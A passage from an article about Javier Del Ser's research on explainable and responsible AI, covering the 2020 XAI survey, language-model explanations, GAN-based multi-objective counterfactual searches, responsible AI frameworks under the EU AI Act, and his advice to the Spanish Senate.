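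The lack of an agreed way to measure explanations is a bigger problem. Suppose one decision tree agrees with the bank's model in 95% of cases but has 200 branches, while another agrees in 85% and has five. The first explains the model more accurately, but the second is easier to follow. Without an agreed measure, a researcher can call either one better. The team wrote that a measure should cover how satisfied people are with an explanation, how well it improves their understanding, and how it affects their trust and performance. They did not propose one because they thought researchers should first agree on what explainability is.

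Del Ser, Díaz-Rodríguez and Herrera took up the question in 2023 with Ali, Abuhmed and five other researchers. Their paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, has the same main title as the earlier survey and reviews 410 articles published between January 2016 and October 2022. It makes the assessment of explanations one of four main categories, alongside data explainability, model explainability and post-hoc methods. It also collects the available metrics, datasets and software, and keeps the earlier emphasis on audience by recommending different explanations for different types of user.

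This addresses the complaint that the 2020 survey had neglected measurement, but researchers cannot tell from a list of metrics which one to trust. Better scoring of post-hoc explanations also does not meet Rudin's objection, because a bank that knows its explanations are right 90% of the time still cannot tell a particular applicant whether theirs is right.

Del Ser also co-wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a later manifesto on the field's open problems. According to Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, the paper won the 2025 best paper award of *Information Fusion*.

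### Large language models

The team wrote the survey before large language models came into wide use. It covers recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, and notes that few researchers had tried to explain them. It has only a few sentences on transformers, the design behind today's language models, and one of those is about a system that composes music.

The survey's division between transparent models and models that need post-hoc explanations still applies to language models. A language model with billions of parameters is not transparent at any of the three levels, so it needs post-hoc explanations. Some of these are easy to apply. If a bank uses a language model to recommend loan decisions, an analyst can delete the applicant's postcode from the prompt and see whether the recommendation changes. Simplification is harder, because a small decision tree can imitate a model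 that answers yes or no, but not one that writes a page of free text.

Text explanations have changed most. The survey describes methods that learn to generate text about a model's results. A language model can now generate an explanation of its own answer on request, with one version for the applicant and another for the analyst. This fits the 2020 definition almost literally, but it makes the gap in that definition more serious, because the explanation may contain clear and plausible reasons that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Rudin's demand that an explanation match the model's actual computation applies here too, and fluent writing is no evidence of a match.

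Herrera's *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described language models as the peak of size and complexity in AI, and argued that explainability has a key role in keeping decisions accountable. His *Reflections and attentiveness on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2025) discussed the field's critics and collaboration between people and AI. *Co-Explainers* (2026), by Herrera, Salvador García (another author of the 2020 survey) and colleagues, argued for interactive explanation as a way to reduce harm. Interaction suits chatbots well because users can ask follow-up questions, but if the model's first explanation was false, its answers may be false too.

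### Citations

Tecnalia's research portal lists 9,856 citations for Barredo Arrieta and colleagues in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, but gives no date for the count.

The survey makes up roughly a third of Del Ser's citations. On 1 February 2024, the citation index Exaly listed 3,332 citations for the survey and 10,279 for all his work, a share of 32%. His second most cited paper on Exaly, the 2019 review of bio-inspired computation, had 430. Comparisons using more recent totals give similar shares but are less reliable than Exaly's because they combine figures from different databases. The survey's Scopus count equals about 30% of the 33,000 citations that Tecnalia reported for him in November 2025, and 41% of the 24,200 on Rankless, a site that uses the OpenAlex database.

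## Later work on trustworthy AI and advice to government

After the 2020 survey, Del Ser worked increasingly on trustworthy AI, meaning AI that meets legal, ethical and technical requirements such as robustness, fairness, transparency and human oversight. He has run experiments to find better counterfactual explanations and has done conceptual work on what an organisation should be able to show about an AI system before and after it goes into use. He has also advised public bodies in Spain.

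### Counterfactuals with competing goals

Many changes to an input would have led a model to a different decision, but most are no help as counterfactual explanations. A bank's model might accept a rejected applicant if the form gave an income of €10 million, but the applicant learns nothing from that. In *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations*, Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2024) argue that a counterfactual has to balance three goals: it should be plausible, meaning that such an input could really occur; it should differ little from the original; and it should have a strong effect on the model's output, which the team call adversarial power.

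These goals often conflict. In the earlier loan example, the applicant asked for €15,000 and was refused because the predicted risk was 30% and the bank required less than 20%. Here are three possible changes to the application, with invented numbers. Size is the proportion by which a figure on the form changes, and plausibility is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the new form resembles real ones.

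| Change | Size | Plausibility | New predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: borrow €9,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% |
| B: borrow €4,500 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8% |
| C: borrow €15,000 but earn 50% more | 0.5 | 0.7 | 18% |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A dominates C because it is smaller, more plausible and lowers the risk further, so nobody who cares only about these three goals would choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has a much stronger effect but A is smaller and more plausible.

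A multi-objective search discards options like C and returns the rest as a set of compromises, known as a Pareto front. Combining the goals into one score would require someone to decide beforehand how much plausibility matters compared with a small change. The full set lets people choose for themselves. The applicant only needs to get below 20% and would prefer A, while a developer might look at B to see how far the loan size can move the prediction.

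None of the three goals covers whether a person can act on the explanation. For example, a counterfactual may be plausible but require the applicant to be ten years older. Some other counterfactual methods let users forbid such changes.

### Searching for realistic images

Del Ser and his co-authors tested the idea on images and three-dimensional shapes, as described in a 2022 preprint of the study, *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*. Changing individual pixels would mostly produce noise, so they used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One generates images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the first network can make realistic changes to an image, and the second network's output serves as the plausibility score.

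For photographs of faces, the search works with attributes such as hair colour or a smile. It treats a candidate as a list of changes to these attributes, δ, and measures its size as

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

A change of 0.3 in hair colour and 0.4 in the smile therefore has a size of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The search starts with 100 random lists and uses a genetic algorithm to combine and alter them. The GAN produces an image from each new list, and the program scores the image on the three goals. The program keeps the best compromises between the goals and repeats the process for 50 generations, or about 5,000 candidates. The genetic algorithm is a metaheuristic, the subject of Del Ser's earlier research, which he was now using to examine a neural network.

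The search needs only the examined model's output scores, so an outside auditor could use it without access to the model's internal settings. The auditor would still need a GAN trained on similar data.

### Results from six classifiers

The team examined six image and shape classifiers. For each, they picked a starting example at random and searched for changes that would move the classifier towards another answer.

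| Classifier's task | Starting example | What the search changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe or other footwear | A man's shoe | Colour, while keeping the shape |
| Man or woman | The actor Viggo Mortensen | Hair colour, smile and glasses |
| 1,000 kinds of object | A fiddler crab, with pyjamas as the target | Mostly colour |
| Chair or Xbox | A chair | A denser middle part |
| Cathedral or office | A cathedral | A whiter background |
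| Handwritten digits | A 4 | Missing parts of strokes |

The crab is the clearest example of the conflict between the goals. The search found no clearly plausible image that had a strong effect. The plausible images still had crab legs, and only colour connected the others to pyjamas.

The faces revealed a bias that a developer would have missed by checking each attribute separately. Men in the training photographs wore glasses more often than women did, so glasses alone should have made the classifier more likely to choose "man". But most people with glasses, blonde hair and an open smile were women. When the search used glasses to make the classifier label Mortensen a woman, it also gave him blonde hair and a smile.

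In most of the tests, Del Ser and colleagues explained the result by looking for a matching pattern in the training data. For instance, none of the cathedral photographs had a completely overcast sky, which would explain why a white background confused the classifier. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by adding photographs of cathedrals under overcast skies and retraining the classifier.

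They came closer to such a test with the digits. They suspected that broken digits fooled the classifier because nearly all its training examples were complete, so they added a class of partly erased digits and repeated the search. The search could no longer succeed just by erasing part of a stroke, and the images it produced did not look like digits at all.

That supports their diagnosis, but it also exposes a problem with the method. The new images still counted as plausible under the GAN, even though the team could not recognise them as digits. The plausibility score is a neural network's estimate of how much an image resembles the training data, and the person who needs the explanation may judge the image differently.

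The experiments also can't show how common these weaknesses are, because they used only one starting example per classifier. Some of the classifiers were also small. The footwear classifier had 300 images, and the team set aside 60 of them to measure its accuracy, which was 94%. The team judged the counterfactuals themselves and did not compare their method with others. According to the preprint's abstract, the results increase users' trust, but no users took part in the experiments.

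A bank faces the further problem that all six tests used images or shapes, while a loan application is a table of figures. Del Ser later co-wrote a paper on a different method, *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)*, which generates counterfactuals from the shape of the data and can work with any kind of model.

### Trustworthy AI and responsible AI systems

Counterfactuals can expose faults in a model, but they do not determine who must look for those faults or who is accountable for them. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues address both questions in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). They define a responsible AI system as one that "ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use", in line with its specifications and the rules of its field. The concept most likely comes from *Connecting the dots in trustworthy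 Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and others.

The team warn against treating "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" as synonyms. They use "trustworthy AI" for all the technical approaches and tools for building safe, legal and ethical AI, including explainability, robustness and fairness. "Responsible AI" emphasises ethical and legal use, especially whether someone can audit the system and who is liable for its decisions.

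The distinction between trustworthy AI and responsible AI systems is less clear than Del Ser and his co-authors suggest. Their seven requirements for trustworthy AI include accountability, which they explain as making systems auditable and assigning responsibility for failures. That is almost the definition of a responsible AI system. The more useful difference is in scope, because trustworthy AI covers everything one might want from AI in general, while an audit covers only the requirements that apply to a particular system in its field. A bank's loan model and a hospital's diagnostic tool could both be responsible systems after passing quite different audits.

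In January 2026 the team revised the paper and renamed it *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems*. The first version had four parts: regulation, trustworthy AI technology, auditability together with accountability, and governance. The revision has five: domain definition, trustworthy AI design, auditability, accountability and governance. It puts more weight on how these parts affect each other. For example, if a bank finds after launch that its model makes more errors for self-employed applicants, it may have to change the design or stop using the model for them.

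### What an auditor could check

The 2025 version contains several requirements that an auditor could test. One is that developers define a system's operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the loan model, this might be personal loans of up to €50,000 to residents of Spain. An auditor could then search the bank's records for loans outside those limits.

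Another demand is that developers train a system only on data that were available at the date of its decisions. Suppose a bank tests a model on applications from 2022, but the training data include credit records that someone corrected in 2024. The model will seem more accurate than it would have been in 2022, because it was trained on information that nobody had at the time. An auditor can check for this directly if the records are dated.

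Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also want a system to recognise inputs unlike those in its training data and either warn the user or decline to make a prediction. This is sensible, because a model can produce a confident-looking number even when its training data provides no basis for one. Del Ser has worked on this problem himself, including in one of his 2026 papers, on detecting unfamiliar objects. But the requirement doesn't specify how unfamiliar an input must be before the system should warn the user or decline.

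Say a bank receives 10,000 ordinary applications and 100 unfamiliar ones. With a cautious setting, its detector flags 5% of the ordinary applications and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, which means 500 needless warnings and 20 missed cases. With a more relaxed setting, it flags 1% and 50%, which means 100 needless warnings and 50 missed cases. Both settings produce warnings about unfamiliar applications, but the auditor would need to know how much harm a missed case does before deciding whether either is acceptable.

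The same gap affects fairness, robustness and explanations. The team acknowledge that someone still has to develop suitable measures for each high-risk use, and they describe certification as understudied. For explanations, they repeat the 2020 survey's definition, which does not require an explanation to be true, but they write that a system's predictions become more robust and reproducible the closer its explanations come to the actual causes. They also call for lists of checks on explanations for each high-risk use. Such lists would be most useful if they tested explanations against what the model computes.

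### Reliance on the EU AI Act

The 2025 version builds on the European Union's AI Act, which the team consider the most developed AI regulation. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, banning some uses, such as social scoring by governments, and setting strict duties for high-risk ones, including credit scoring, recruitment and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use good data, keep logs and technical documentation, inform users, allow human oversight, and ensure accuracy and security. Some of these duties, such as keeping logs, are easy to check, but others, such as allowing adequate oversight, again call for judgement.

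The paper's account of the law is careless. It says that the Act had not yet come into force, but it had, in August 2024, though most of its duties did not apply yet. The paper also lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among recent advances in regulation, although President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, before the paper appeared.

The team expected most of the Act to apply in 2026, two years after its publication. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The framework defines a responsible system partly by the regulation that applies, so during the delay a bank can meet that part of the definition with less effort, even though a mistaken refusal harms the applicant just as much. The bank must still meet its specifications,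 but it writes those itself. The framework would be more stable if it set some minimum requirements that did not depend on the law.

### General-purpose AI and healthcare

Defining a domain is easier for a loan model than for a system that people can use for almost anything. Del Ser had already written about such systems with Triguero, Molina, Poyatos and Herrera in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (2024). They distinguish closed-world systems, which handle a fixed range of tasks, from open-world ones, which can adapt to tasks their developers did not plan for. They look for systems that can, among other things, recognise their own limitations. The later requirement to warn or decline is especially important for open-world systems, because their developers cannot list all the permitted uses in advance. An organisation can still define the domain of its own application.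 For example, a bank that uses a chatbot to answer mortgage questions can test it on those questions and block others.

In a 2026 paper, Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and two co-authors set out requirements for medical AI, using heart disease as their main example. They organise the requirements by the people involved, such as patients, clinicians and regulators, and by the stage of care. They also find that the requirements can conflict in practice. The paper adapts requirements to a single sector, as the responsible AI framework calls for, and keeps the survey's emphasis on audience.

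### Advice to public bodies

Del Ser has been a member of the expert group for Spain's research strategy on AI. In April 2025 he appeared before the Spanish Senate's Committee on Science, Innovation and Universities for a study of AI's importance for the use of data and for other fields that benefit society.

The conservative People's Party (PP) had promoted the study. The PP (2024) announced that about a dozen experts would appear, and Javier Márquez, one of its senators, said the aim was to promote the understanding and ethical development of AI while keeping users safe. The best-known speaker was Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, who appeared on 16 December 2024 (Senate, *Diario de Sesiones*, 2024).

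Del Ser spoke about the economy and business. According to Tecnalia, he presented data on AI's contribution to economic output and productivity, and discussed automation, the demand for new skills, and AI's role in global competition. He also covered the ethical and regulatory challenges of using AI in business decisions. A debate with the senators followed. Tecnalia's notice lists these topics but does not include his positions on them.

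His joint papers are more specific. In the 2025 paper on responsible AI, he and his co-authors support regulation that reduces risks and protects human rights but leaves room for innovation. They warn that biased recruitment systems could deny people jobs. They want organisations to keep monitoring AI systems after certification, and they describe AI safety mainly in terms of security, reliability and resilience.

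In the 2024 paper on general-purpose systems, Del Ser and his four co-authors also mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. They think it may still be far off, though they note that people consider it a risk to society. The remark is brief, jointly written and older than the large advances of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence of what Del Ser now thinks about the most powerful AI systems.
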